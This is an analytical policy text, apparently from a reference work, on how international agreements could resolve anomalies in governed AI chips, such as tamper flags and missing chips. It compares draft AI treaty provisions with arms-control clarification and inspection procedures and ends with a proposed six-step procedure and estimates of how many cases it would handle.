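Researchers, not governments, have written the proposals for handling anomalies in AI chips, and they borrowed many of the steps from older treaties. The most detailed draft gives a government five days to answer a question, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. It also lets the United States and China veto any challenge inspection of their own sites. The problem of telling a fault from cheating remains largely unsolved.

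### Five rising responses

Baker and colleagues studied how states could check rules on AI projects that use thousands of chips for months. They expect merely suggestive evidence from whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies, and technical tests that raise alarms with legitimate explanations. They list five responses, from mildest to most severe:

1. Request clarification. A simple question may settle the matter, and a standing consultative commission can help.
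2. Investigate the suspicious area. The verifier uses its ordinary methods more intensively there, for instance by interviewing more employees or testing a larger share of the chips. This would cost too much to do everywhere. The cost also gives the inspected party a reason to be careful and avoid such investigations.
3. Use more intrusive methods than the rules normally allow, with the inspected party's cooperation.
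4. Demand a precautionary pause. In extreme cases, the party switches off some or all of its AI chips during the investigation.
5. Impose part of a penalty, or impose a penalty with some probability.

The third response is to give up some secrecy. An automated compliance test would normally output a single bit, yes or no, so that it reveals almost nothing else. During an investigation it could output more, but a few kilobytes might reveal an algorithm, and terabytes could hold a whole model. People could also examine the party's declarations directly. The party's own employees would do this first, since they may already have access, and foreign inspectors would read its code only if that failed.

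A pause shows that no violation is continuing in the declared data centres, but not whether one is continuing in hidden ones. It could also cost an innocent party a great deal of money.

Partial penalties are meant to stop a party from splitting a large violation into several ambiguous ones. They are the hardest of the five to defend because they will sometimes punish a party that did nothing wrong. Inspecting a party more often when it has many unexplained faults would discourage the same tactic and do less harm to innocent parties.

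A cheating party might refuse to cooperate. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat refusal as a sign of a violation or define refusal itself as a violation. The second option is safer because refusal is easy to establish, as it was when Russia stopped attending the New START commission.

### Five days to answer

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full treaty text with commentary. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of AI much smarter than humans. Their treaty would ban large training runs and require any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared and monitored facility.

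Article XI sets out what happens when one party has a concern about another, including a concern about an ambiguous situation:

1. The concerned party notifies the other party. It also informs the treaty's Executive Council and the Director-General, who heads its technical body.
2. The other party acknowledges the notice within 36 hours and provides clarification within five days.
3. If this does not resolve the issue, the concerned party can ask the Council for help. The Council shares relevant information and can have the technical body collect documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution.
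4. If the Council determines that there was a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the party give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which may include military strikes.

Scher and colleagues chose five days because digital developments spread quickly, and they think even that may be too long. Five days should be enough to read a log or test a battery but may not be to trace a missing shipment through several companies, so a party might need to give a partial answer and a date for the rest. The article sets no deadlines for the Council, so a dispute could stall there.

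The draft also leaves little room for private correspondence, because the Council learns of every formal concern at the start. For a smaller country, even a question about paperwork would go directly to the US and Chinese governments.

### Who can block an inspection

Under Article III, the Council initially consists of the United States and China, although it can add members. It needs consensus for every decision to act, and the article makes no exception for a member under suspicion. The Council therefore could not find either country in violation without that country's consent.

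The same applies to challenge inspections under Article X. Any party can request one, and the Council can approve it, ask for more information or drop the matter. If the Council approves, the host must give access within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials from another party may watch the site and inspect people and vehicles that leave. Both the host and the requesting party must approve the inspectors. Each party must accept up to 20 such inspections a year, unless the Council changes the limit.

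Some of these rules are stricter than those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives hosts more time and does not allow inspectors to search people. Searching people matters more for AI because someone could carry a stolen model out on a small drive.

Scher and colleagues cite the Convention as their model but reverse its voting rule. Under the Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority of the Council blocks it. Under their draft, a single Council member can block an inspection, including one on its own territory, but countries outside the Council cannot.

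They argue that the arrangement reflects the power of the two countries, and that no AI agreement would work without them. They also provide substitutes. Each country would run its own verification effort and receive all of the technical body's information. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve medium-sized training runs in person. Declared data centres would be under continuous on-site verification, so a tamper flag there would not require a challenge inspection.

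The veto would do the most harm at undeclared sites in the United States or China, where a challenge inspection might be the only way to settle a suspicion. Taking away the suspected member's vote would not solve this in a two-member Council, because the accuser would then decide alone. The Council would need more members, or some other body would have to approve inspections.

The limit of 20 inspections could also be too low. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the technical measures in eight proposals, six of which include challenge inspections. It cites an estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres with about 10,000 H100s or more but might miss smaller ones. The draft treaty covers clusters hundreds of times smaller, which could fit in an ordinary office building. Koopmanschap and Barten deliberately leave out dispute resolution, so they do not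 address who should decide which buildings to inspect.

### Broken and missing chips

Article V addresses a common excuse for missing chips, that they were broken or discarded. It counts broken, defective and surplus chips as working chips until the technical body has arranged certification of their destruction. Owners may not destroy chips without oversight, and they need permission to salvage or resell parts.

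This rule requires the owner to produce either the dead chip or a certificate. Otherwise, a country could report 500 chips as scrapped and move them to a secret site. The burden is modest, since a dead chip takes up little space. The rule is less helpful after a theft or a fire, when an honest owner may have neither.

Other clauses make gaps in the records easier to spot. Each party must submit a register of its covered clusters within 120 days, with serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. It must give 14 days' notice before moving chips, but it can report an emergency move as soon as practicable.

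The first chip registers would probably have many gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company. Some of the other 4.5 million belong to smaller known companies, but hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. Treating every old gap as a sign of cheating would overload the procedure in its first months. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention faced a similar problem with late declarations and mostly responded with reminders and practical help.

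Under a useful rule in Article VII, owners must switch off chips if the technical body decides that its methods cannot give enough assurance about how those chips are being used. Inspectors or approved equipment must then confirm that the chips stay off. This resembles the precautionary pause, but the decision depends only on whether verification works, so nobody has to allege a violation. The weakness is again that either Council member can veto the technical body's decision.

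The draft is stricter about training runs. Article II presumes that unauthorized AI development beyond the treaty's limits is aimed at creating superintelligence, even if a company miscalculated the size of a run. An honest government can deal with such a mistake under Article IV, which requires it to report and halt the run and allows the run to resume only with the technical body's approval.

### Protective actions

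Article XII lets any party act alone against a state or other actor if there is "credible evidence" that it is developing superintelligence, or is about to, in violation of the treaty. Permitted measures include sabotage by hacking, seizure of chips and military attacks on AI hardware. They must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. The acting party must publicly state its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and the other parties agree not to retaliate.

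Scher and colleagues hope that Article XI is fast enough for parties to wait for a ruling before they attack. Article XII does not require them to wait, but they are expected to try other measures first, except in emergencies. The article's examples include sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, but not requests for an explanation or an inspection.

The draft's rules on challenge inspections and attacks are its most dangerous part. A challenge inspection requires "credible information", a standard hardly lower than the one for an attack. If China vetoed an inspection of a suspicious building, the United States could still bomb it under Article XII. The Council reviews each action afterwards, but the country that carried it out could veto an unfavourable finding.

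The drafters reply that states will defend themselves regardless of a treaty's terms, and that written conditions may help prevent misuse. This is reasonable, but the conditions should include a clarification request and an offer of inspection unless there is no time for them. Attacks can also make the facts harder to establish, as the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear plants did.

### Telling a fault from cheating

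*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a newer working paper by Cankaya from the same institute, shows how technical anomalies could arise. In the proposed system, devices on a data centre's network cables compute a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the traffic. The verifier receives only the hashes. It later picks some at random, and the owner must supply the matching data inside a secure facility, where computers rerun the AI computations to see whether they get the same result.

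The check can fail in three ways. If the data are missing or do not match the hash, the owner has failed the test. If the rerun gives a different result, the owner may have misdescribed the work, or something may have malfunctioned. If the two sides' computers produce different outputs, they release no result. The last two failures lead to an investigation, but Cankaya leaves open what it would involve because the question is partly political.

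Rerunning a computation honestly can give a different result for several reasons. Baker and colleagues note that computers round numbers, so adding them in a different order can change the total slightly. Some AI models also process a request differently depending on which other requests arrive with it. Owners can prevent most of these differences by recording the settings and using consistent arithmetic.

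Random memory errors are harder to prevent, but they are rare. Baker and colleagues cite studies with upper estimates of roughly one and 30 errors per billion hours of a device's operation. At those rates, a data centre running 100,000 chips all year (876 million chip-hours) would have about one to 26 errors. Repeating the computation should expose most of them, because a random error is unlikely to happen twice in the same place.

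Cankaya worries that a cheater could blame such faults. In theory, cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the gain. If the chance is 50 percent and the loss is four times the gain, the expected loss is twice the gain. But if the cheater can pass off 60 percent of detections as malfunctions, the expected loss falls to 0.8 times the gain, and cheating becomes worthwhile.

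Cankaya therefore wants the system tested in advance to identify typical false alarms and their causes. The parties would also agree on a series of increasingly detailed disclosures that always ends by attributing an anomaly to either technical error or malice. The testing is worthwhile, but no procedure can guarantee an answer. The IAEA, for example, closed its questions about the Fordow particles without proof that Iran's explanation was true. An AI agreement would also need a way to record an anomaly as unexplained and keep monitoring.

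The verifier might also cause faults on purpose. Each wrong result its equipment deliberately produced could leak one bit of the owner's secrets. Cankaya proposes an agreed fault rate, above which suspicion would arise. This is a good idea because it applies to both sides, and either can raise the problem without proving intent.

If automated tests cannot settle a question, people may have to investigate it. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes how human assessors could do this while disclosing little information. They would work in a data centre that both sides monitor, preferably in a neutral country, and see only what the inspected party agreed to show them. They would then report one bit per judgment, perhaps by raising a flag visible to observers outside.

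Assessors can't be made to forget what they learn, so Harack and colleagues suggest barring them from working for governments or major AI companies for several years. In extreme cases, assessors might have to live and work in isolation for years. They acknowledge that isolation would be unworkable in most situations, but it might be worth the hardship if an important agreement would otherwise collapse. In an ambiguous case, a one-bit verdict also gives neither side an explanation that could help prevent the next false alarm.

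### Questions about real chips

Governments already have suspicions about AI chips but no agreed way to settle them. In May 2025, members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported advanced chips to have location verification. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in the H20, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and told Nvidia to explain the risks and submit evidence.

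Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely. In the following weeks, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20. They may have had other reasons, since China also wanted its companies to use domestic chips.

The summons looked like a clarification request, but the two sides had not agreed on what would count as a sufficient answer. Nvidia could not have proved that the chip contained no backdoor. Cankaya cites researchers who hid a malicious change in a chip by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding circuits. Even an electron microscope could hardly detect the change. A question about a specific feature or signal would have been easier to answer.

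The American bill shows that a feature one side adds as a safeguard can look like an anomaly to the other. A chip that reports its location to an American server would help the United States catch smugglers, but a Chinese engineer who found the signal without having been told about it would have good reason to be alarmed. An agreement would have to require that such features be declared to both sides in advance.

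Some versions of the bill also include a duty to report tampering. A text published by the House China Select Committee would require export licence holders to promptly tell the Commerce Department if they obtained credible information that someone had tampered with a chip or tried to. They would also have to report chips in the wrong place or with the wrong user. The department would have 180 days after enactment to impose this duty. An August amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2025) extended that to a year.

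It is unclear whether the bill still includes the tampering duty. In March 2026, FDD Action (2026), a group that supports the bill, described the reporting rule as covering diversion and did not mention tampering. If the duty remains, exporters will have to judge whether a tamper flag that may have been caused by a dead battery counts as credible information. Exporters that fear penalties will probably report nearly everything.

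The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version that month. Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that this version lists inspections as only one of several options and calls them "periodic". Owners who know when inspectors are coming could move the evidence beforehand.

The US semiconductor industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In mid-November 2026 the bill was not yet law, and lawmakers were considering including it in the annual defence bill.

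## What the procedures have in common and where they differ

Most clarification procedures start with a question and let the questioned state explain before anyone reaches a conclusion. They also depend on that state for much of the evidence, because it controls the sites, records and staff. The table compares six procedures from existing or expired treaties with the draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues.

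| Procedure | Who asks | Deadline | Who decides | Can the suspect block it? | Record of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 commission | Either government | None for an answer | Both governments, by agreement | Yes | Settled most questions of the 1970s; failed on the Krasnoyarsk radar |
| New START commission | Either government | Meeting within 45 days of the requested date | Both governments, by agreement | Yes | Settled technical matters but not the converted launchers; Russia stopped attending in 2022 |
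| Open Skies commission | Any party | Extraordinary session within 15 days | All parties, by consensus | Yes, and so can any other party | More than 90 decisions; Kaliningrad and the Georgian border stayed open |
| Chemical clarification | Any member | Ten days for an answer | The asking state judges the answer; the Council can call in experts | No, but it can send an empty answer | Informal contacts settled most doubts; Russia's 2021 reply about Navalny explained nothing |
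| Chemical challenge inspection | Any member | Access within 108 hours of the inspectors' arrival | It goes ahead unless 31 of 41 Council members object | No, but it can delay and limit access | No requests by 2025 |
| IAEA complementary access | The agency | At least 24 hours' notice, less during a visit; no general deadline for answers | The agency picks the place; its Board can find non-compliance by majority | It can refuse entry but cannot veto a finding | Regular use in many countries; none in Iran since 2021 |
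| Draft AI treaty | Any party | Five days for an answer; 24 hours for access | The Executive Council, by consensus | The United States and China can; others cannot | None |

Whether the suspected government has a veto does not seem to decide whether a procedure gets used. The challenge inspection is the hardest step to block, and nobody has tried it. The three commissions gave every suspected government a veto and still settled many questions. The veto may have helped, since a government could raise a concern without starting a process that neither side could stop. It did not help once a government had decided not to cooperate.

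### A rival or a secretariat

States tend to answer a rival's question or restriction with one of their own. The Soviet side in the 1972 commission tried to raise as many complaints as the Americans did. Russia answered the questions about Navalny with its own questions, and the United States responded to Russia's limit on flights over Kaliningrad by limiting flights over Hawaii.

An inspectorate has no missile silos or chemical plants of its own, so a government it questions cannot respond by complaining about them. Dai, a political scientist who compares how treaties gather information on compliance, points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out both routine and special nuclear safeguards inspections itself. The OPCW's staff can raise doubts from their routine work, but only a government can request a challenge inspection.

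An inspectorate's neutrality has limits. Baker notes that nuclear inspectors looking for undeclared sites receive tips from national intelligence agencies. In 2020 Iran refused inspectors access partly because some of the information came from Israel.

A rival can also offer a trade, which a secretariat cannot. The United States accepted measurements of its own warhead covers much like those it wanted from Russia. The IAEA has nothing comparable of its own to open to inspection, so it can offer a state little except a clean report.

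### Routine and exceptional steps

Baker describes the political bar for visiting a suspect site as "much lower" with an Additional Protocol. Inspectors make such visits in many countries, so a request need not embarrass anyone, and a refusal stands out. Challenge inspections and special inspections under the older nuclear agreements have no such background of ordinary visits. North Korea treated the 1993 request for a special inspection as a reason to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

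Routine visits make it easy to question a government that wants to stay in good standing, but they give inspectors no leverage over a government that does not care about its standing. Most states that accept an Additional Protocol probably have nothing to hide, so their cooperation is little evidence of how a violator would behave. Iran stopped applying its protocol when relations deteriorated.

The draft AI treaty would allow up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. Each would require credible information about dangerous AI activities, so each would be an accusation, even though the number makes them sound almost routine.

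### Facts and rules

More access can settle a dispute about facts, as it did with the unfamiliar Soviet silos of 1973. It could do little to settle the disputes over the converted submarine tubes, the distance limit over Kaliningrad or the status of Abkhazia, because the governments mostly agreed on what had happened and disagreed about what the treaty required.

When governments settled a dispute about a rule, they usually wrote a more precise one, as they did for air-defence radars on test ranges and for warhead covers. Neither side had to give up much in those two cases, which probably explains why they could agree. A new rule for the converted launchers could have required the United States to give up much more.

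Some disputes, including the one over Kaliningrad, involve both kinds of disagreement, so separating the two questions at the start helps even if only one has an answer.

### The price of refusing

The procedures usually provide some penalty for a government that refuses to take part, but the penalties have tended to come late or to hurt both sides. The American countermeasures over New START ended more of the data exchange, and Syria lost its vote in the OPCW only after about seven years of questions. The IAEA's Board can act on a refusal alone, but North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT before the Board had voted.

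Under the draft AI treaty, a refusal by the United States or China would have no formal cost unless another country acted alone.

### The managerial view

Scholars disagree about why states comply with treaties, and the answer affects how much to expect from consultation. Chayes and Chayes argue in *On Compliance* (1993) that governments rarely set out to break an agreement. They attribute most apparent breaches to unclear rules, a lack of money or staff, or the time large changes take. Other scholars call this the managerial view because it treats a breach as a problem for the parties to manage together.

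Chayes and Chayes give several reasons to expect compliance. A government can decline to sign a treaty that does not suit it, and negotiation adjusts the text to the interests of those that do sign. Officials then follow the rules routinely, because weighing the pros and cons each time would take too much effort. Most governments also feel some obligation to keep their word. Sanctions are expensive and hard to organize, so treaty members should rely mainly on explanation, clearer rules and practical help.

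Chayes and Chayes include the ABM Treaty among their examples of unclear rules. In the 1980s the United States wanted to develop missile defences in space, but the treaty, as Congress insisted on reading it, banned tests of their "components". A special legal unit in the Defense Department checked each planned test against detailed internal rules and concluded that the devices were not capable enough to count as components. The rules were secret, and no Soviet lawyer had approved them. Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests on the same basis. The American lawyers may have applied their rules in good faith, but the Soviet Union had no way to know.

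Chayes and Chayes also reject perfect compliance as a standard. American police tolerate driving about ten miles an hour over the limit on highways, and treaties can likewise survive limited noncompliance. For example, the ABM Treaty stayed in force throughout the Krasnoyarsk dispute.

### The enforcement view

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that states generally keep their agreements, but think this is mainly because most agreements require little of them. They imagine a school district that has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75 percent. A school board member counts no more wrong notes at its concerts than at the next district's and concludes that rehearsals are useless, though the orchestra may have switched to easier music.

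The equivalent of difficult music is what Downs and colleagues call the "depth" of a treaty, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. They illustrate its importance with a model in which two countries agree to cut tariffs. Either can gain for a while by cheating, after which the other retaliates by restoring its own tariffs for *n* periods. The treaty holds only if

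gain from cheating ≤ *L* × (δ + δ² + … + δ*ⁿ*)

where *L* is the cheater's loss in each period of retaliation and δ is the weight it gives to the next period compared with the present one. Downs and colleagues set δ at 0.95. Two periods of retaliation then count for about 1.85 times *L*, and endless retaliation for 19 times *L*. In their example, two periods are enough to protect a tariff cut of 5 percent. Even endless retaliation cannot protect a cut of more than about 37 percent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty.

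If this is right, deeper agreements need stronger enforcement, and Downs and colleagues find some evidence of this outside arms control. Under the older world trade rules, either party to a dispute could veto the ruling. When governments agreed to open their markets further in the 1990s, they also reversed this rule, and a ruling now stands unless every member rejects it. Arms control procedures differ in the same way, since a suspected state can block a decision in the Open Skies commission but can't block a chemical challenge inspection on its own.

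Their other good example is oil pollution. For more than 20 years, tankers discharged far more oil at sea than the rules allowed. From 1978, governments required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate. A day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, and compliance became almost perfect. The penalty mattered, but so did the new rule, because an inspector can check a tank in port much more easily than a discharge in mid-ocean.

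### How the theories fit the cases

The managerial view fits most of the known cases, including the Soviet Union's late dismantling of launchers in 1976, the missing chemical declarations and the missed deadline for destroying chemical weapons. Threats would probably have achieved less in all three.

Chayes and Chayes attribute most noncompliance to ambiguity or incapacity, but this explanation fits the most serious cases badly. It doesn't account for the bombs that Syria hid. Iran's failure to explain the uranium at Varamin and Turquzabad also looks deliberate, though some records may really no longer exist. Chayes and Chayes themselves make an exception for Krasnoyarsk, while calling the other alleged Soviet violations of arms control treaties contestable. They may be right that deliberate violations are rare, but verification systems exist largely to catch them.

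The Krasnoyarsk case also suggests a risk in being too tolerant. The United States did not react when the Soviet Union built earlier radars as far as 400 kilometres inside its border, arguably still on the "periphery" where the treaty allowed them. The Soviet Union then built the Krasnoyarsk radar about 700 kilometres from the nearest border, and some observers thought the earlier silence had contributed to the choice of site. Nobody can confirm this, but it is a reason to ask about a doubtful case even when the answer itself hardly matters.

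Trapp also considers why a state joined a treaty, which both theories tend to neglect. Syria accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention under threat of attack, and Trapp argues that this made cooperative methods harder to use. The managerial case for expecting compliance assumes that a government negotiated or at least chose its obligations.

The enforcement view explains the early success of the 1972 commission fairly well. The Interim Agreement froze missile launchers when the United States wasn't building any, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it had started. Its successor, SALT II, would have allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Neither government had much reason to cheat under these terms, so a weak commission was enough.

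The INF and START treaties are harder for the theory to explain. They required real cuts and had little formal enforcement, yet their parties settled most disputes. Downs and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that the Soviet Union that would have kept the missiles was disappearing, so the cuts may have been less of a sacrifice than they looked. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because any successful treaty can be redescribed as shallow. Informal threats may also have helped. Dai credits Downs and colleagues with showing that the expectation of punishment for a dramatic breach helped sustain some US–Soviet agreements that contained no penalties.

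Actual punishment has a poor record of producing answers. Syria disclosed nothing after it lost its vote, and Iran reported less after the 2025 attacks than before them. The theory can explain Syria's response, since losing a vote matters little compared with keeping a chemical arsenal. The attacks on Iran were severe enough, but in the model retaliation works only if a state expects to avoid it by complying. Israel's stated reasons for attacking went well beyond the unanswered questions, so Iran could not be confident that answering them would prevent an attack.

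Two of the longest disputes ended because of political change, which had little to do with consultation or punishment. The Soviet government admitted the truth about Krasnoyarsk after its policy had changed, and inspectors found Syria's bombs after its government had fallen. Downs and colleagues acknowledge that new ideas, domestic political transitions, and changes in technology and prices have done more for compliance than dispute resolution and enforcement combined. This is a good reason to keep an unresolved case open, although the state asking for answers cannot count on such a change.

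An agreement like the one Scher and colleagues propose would test both theories. It would ban training AI models with more than 10²⁴ calculations. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about three times that many, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit by mid-2025. Few arms control treaties have required so large a change, so on the enforcement view, states would be strongly tempted to cheat. The first chip inventories would also contain many innocent gaps, as the managerial view predicts.

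### What the public record leaves out

Successful consultations are often secret. The commissions set up in 1972 and under New START met in private, and two parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention that clear up a doubt between themselves need not tell anyone. Failed consultations are more likely to become known, because a frustrated government has a reason to complain in public.

If failures become public more often than successes, the public record could make a procedure look much less effective than it is. For example, if governments raise 100 questions and settle 90, and one in ten successes but nine in ten failures become public, outsiders will hear of nine successes and nine failures, and the procedure will appear to work only half the time.

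Some distortions may make the procedures look more effective than they were. The State Department published its account of the 1970s cases in 1979, when the US government wanted the Senate to approve SALT II, so it had a motive to present the commission as a success. The record also omits violations that nobody detected. Baker reports that the strongest verification systems for nuclear treaties have had no known major failures and caught the few known attempts at serious violations. That is encouraging, but a system that missed a violation would have the same record until somebody found out.

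There is no overall compliance rate to correct these impressions. Chayes and Chayes concede that nobody can measure one, and ask how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They treat a general tendency to comply as a useful assumption and do not claim to have proved it.

The treaties are also a selected group, because governments tend to avoid promises they cannot check. Scher and colleagues give the example of the 1963 test ban, which left out underground nuclear tests because they were difficult to detect. The record therefore provides little evidence about how well consultation would work for rules that are hard to verify, as some AI rules would be.

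Comparisons are somewhat safer between cases that share the same parties and procedure, such as the 1973 silos and the Krasnoyarsk radar, or Fordow and Varamin. In each pair, the question that was resolved was the one where the asking side could check the explanation itself.

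## A worked set of steps for anomalies in governed AI chips

A flagged AI chip should be easier to investigate than most anomalies under older treaties, because the chip is usually still in its rack. Someone can switch it off, seal it and later open it with both sides present. A missing chip can't be examined this way, so a procedure has to treat the two cases differently.

The six steps below are this reference's own illustration of how an agreement could do that. They draw on the published drafts and older treaties, and negotiators would surely change the deadlines. The verifier is an international inspectorate, so the first question about a chip doesn't come from a rival government.

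| Step | Trigger | Deadline | Evidence owed | Who decides | How it closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Automatic log check | A tamper flag, several missed "all OK" signals or a chip missing from the register | 24 hours | Sensor, power and maintenance logs | Software that both sides have tested | The logs match a known fault |
| 2. Operator's explanation | No match in the logs | 10 days, or less if many chips are unexplained | The verifier's sensor data; the operator's records and account of the cause | The verifier | The verifier accepts the explanation |
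| 3. Isolation and joint examination | A late or inadequate answer, or a request for more time | Isolation in 24 hours, report 14 days later | The chip, plus an untouched one from the same batch | Examiners from both sides | They agree on a cause |
| 4. Site visit under managed access | A missing chip, signs of a break-in or a refusal to isolate | 24 hours' notice, report 7 days later | Inventory, rack map, shipping logs and entry to the site | The head of the inspectorate | The report accounts for the chips |
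| 5. Technical commission | A case still open, a dispute about a rule or a pattern across cases | 30 days | The whole file | Engineers from the parties | An agreed cause, a new rule, or an entry as unexplained with extra monitoring |
| 6. Political body | A referral, or a refusal to carry out an earlier step | 30 days | The commission's report and the suspected government's reply | The other member governments, by vote | A finding either way, or an open case with a review date |

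A case that went through all six steps and used all the time allowed would take 94 days.

### From the log to the laboratory

A single missed "all OK" signal usually means a network fault, so the software should open a case only after several are missed. Waiting in the same way kept the monitor in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* from raising false alarms during text generation, even though its check wrongly flagged 0.6 percent of the time windows. But a break in the enclosure's mesh happens only once, so it should open a case immediately.

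An operator could invent a maintenance record after an alarm to explain it away. To prevent this, operators could send the verifier a hash of each day's logs. The logs would stay on site, but nobody could change an entry later without changing the hash. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for all the data that enters or leaves a data centre.

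The verifier should also recheck some of the cases the software closes. Suppose it closes 450 cases a year and 20 of them hide real tampering. If inspectors recheck one closed case in ten, they have about an 88 percent chance of picking at least one of the 20.

At the second step, the verifier sends the operator the sensor reading along with the question. The verifier may not reach a conclusion until the operator has had a chance to reply, as under Article 4.d of the IAEA's Additional Protocol. A cheating operator could use the reading to make up a story that fits it, but the story would also have to fit the hashed logs. If a driver dropped a crate, the operator could supply photographs of it, the carrier's tracking data and the warehouse's receiving report. Avellar and Grunewald already want auditors to match tracking data and receiving reports against export licences.

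A poor answer leads to isolation, and so does a request for more time, even an honest one. Data centres routinely isolate their own machines, so this step need not be a penalty. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) describes how Meta compares the results of the chips in a server and automatically quarantines the server if one chip disagrees with the rest. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an analysis of a cluster with 504 chips in 63 servers, notes that operators also held servers back as a precaution. The cluster kept three servers as spares.

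Isolating servers would cost little. Baker and colleagues assume a rental price of $2 an hour for an H100, so a server with eight of them would earn about $384 a day. Isolating ten such servers for two weeks each would cost about $54,000 in lost rent.

The examiners first have to confirm that they have the right chip. Serial numbers can be forged, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest a stronger check: switching the chip on and authenticating it with its built-in cryptographic key. This won't work if the chip erased its key when it detected tampering.

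Some of the enclosures in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* would go further and destroy the chip, for example with a voltage surge. That may be necessary if an agreement has to prevent any misuse of a stolen chip. But a false alarm would destroy the evidence and a chip worth about $31,000, and 500 false alarms a year would cost almost $16 million. A tamper-evident enclosure, which only shows signs of interference, suits a clarification procedure better and is sufficient for verification, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*.

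The examiners then compare the chip's mesh, battery and sensors with those of an untouched chip. Each side should use its own instruments, because rival governments are unlikely to trust the same electronics. If the two sides' results differ, the report includes both sets and the chip stays under seal.

### From the site visit to the political body

A site visit is for questions that can't be answered by examining a chip in a laboratory, such as where missing chips went or whether neighbouring enclosures have the same marks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as possible today but labour-intensive, so the earlier steps should settle most cases.

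Avellar and Grunewald would have companies submit an inventory with serial numbers, a rack map, and shipping and receiving logs before an inspection. Twenty-four hours is too short to assemble these documents, so for short-notice visits the verifier would need to hold current copies at all times.

Inspectors, not the operator, should choose which chips to test. If 1 percent of the chips in a large hall were dummies, a random check of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Shrouds could cover everything between the selected racks.

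If the shipping logs point to an undeclared building, the inspectors can't inspect it unless the agreement has a separate clause on challenge inspections. Preferably, that clause would let an inspection go ahead unless a large majority votes to block it.

The commission's most useful power may be to write rules. If the sensors in one model of enclosure fail in humid weather, the commission can add that fault to the software's list of known faults, and later cases of the same kind will close at the first step. New rules can require consensus, but any party, or the inspectorate, should be able to refer a case to the political body on its own. Otherwise the suspected government could block the referral and keep the case in the commission indefinitely.

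The commission reports facts, and only the political body can find a party non-compliant. That body needs more than two members, so that the suspected government can lose its vote. Cases stay confidential until they reach this step. If the body has not decided after 30 days, any party may discuss the case in public.

### How many cases would get that far

Suppose a country has 100,000 governed chips and 0.5 percent of them send a flag each year, for 500 cases. If the log check settles 90 percent, operators have to explain the other 50. If their replies settle 80 percent of those, 10 chips go to joint examination. If the examination settles eight, with a site visit where necessary, the commission gets two cases a year.

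The flag rate is a guess, because enclosures of this kind are still only designs, but it is close to one real failure rate. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 AI chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year because of hardware and memory failures.

Faults that interrupt work without ruining a chip are far more common. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that Meta's training system has a failure every 18 minutes at that scale, or about 29,200 a year. Lablup recorded 17 failures in 55 days on its 504 chips, equivalent to about 22,000 a year on 100,000 chips. If every such failure opened a case, the caseload would be roughly 50 times larger, so the caseload depends more on how a flag is defined than on how reliable the chips are.

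Salpekar and colleagues also give some idea of how many cases records could settle. They classified 678 interruptions of a training job on about 32,000 chips and listed only seven, or 1 percent, as unknown. A verifier would probably be left with more unexplained cases. Two of the categories, timeouts and system reboots, identify what happened but not why, and if those count as unexplained, the records settled about 84 percent of cases. A verifier would also have to consider that the operator might be misleading it, which Meta's engineers did not.

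| Assumptions | Flags a year | Operator must explain | Joint examination | Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 500 | 50 | 10 | 2 |
| Records settle 99 percent | 500 | 5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Records settle 84 percent | 500 | 80 | 16 | 3 |
| Each step settles only half | 500 | 250 | 125 | 63 |
| Every failure at Meta's rate counts as a flag | 29,200 | 2,920 | 584 | 117 |
| Base rates for 20.2 million chips | 101,000 | 10,100 | 2,020 | 404 |

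The last row uses the estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite for the number of frontier AI chips in the world. A single commission could hardly handle more than one case a day, so a worldwide agreement would need several panels or a better log check.

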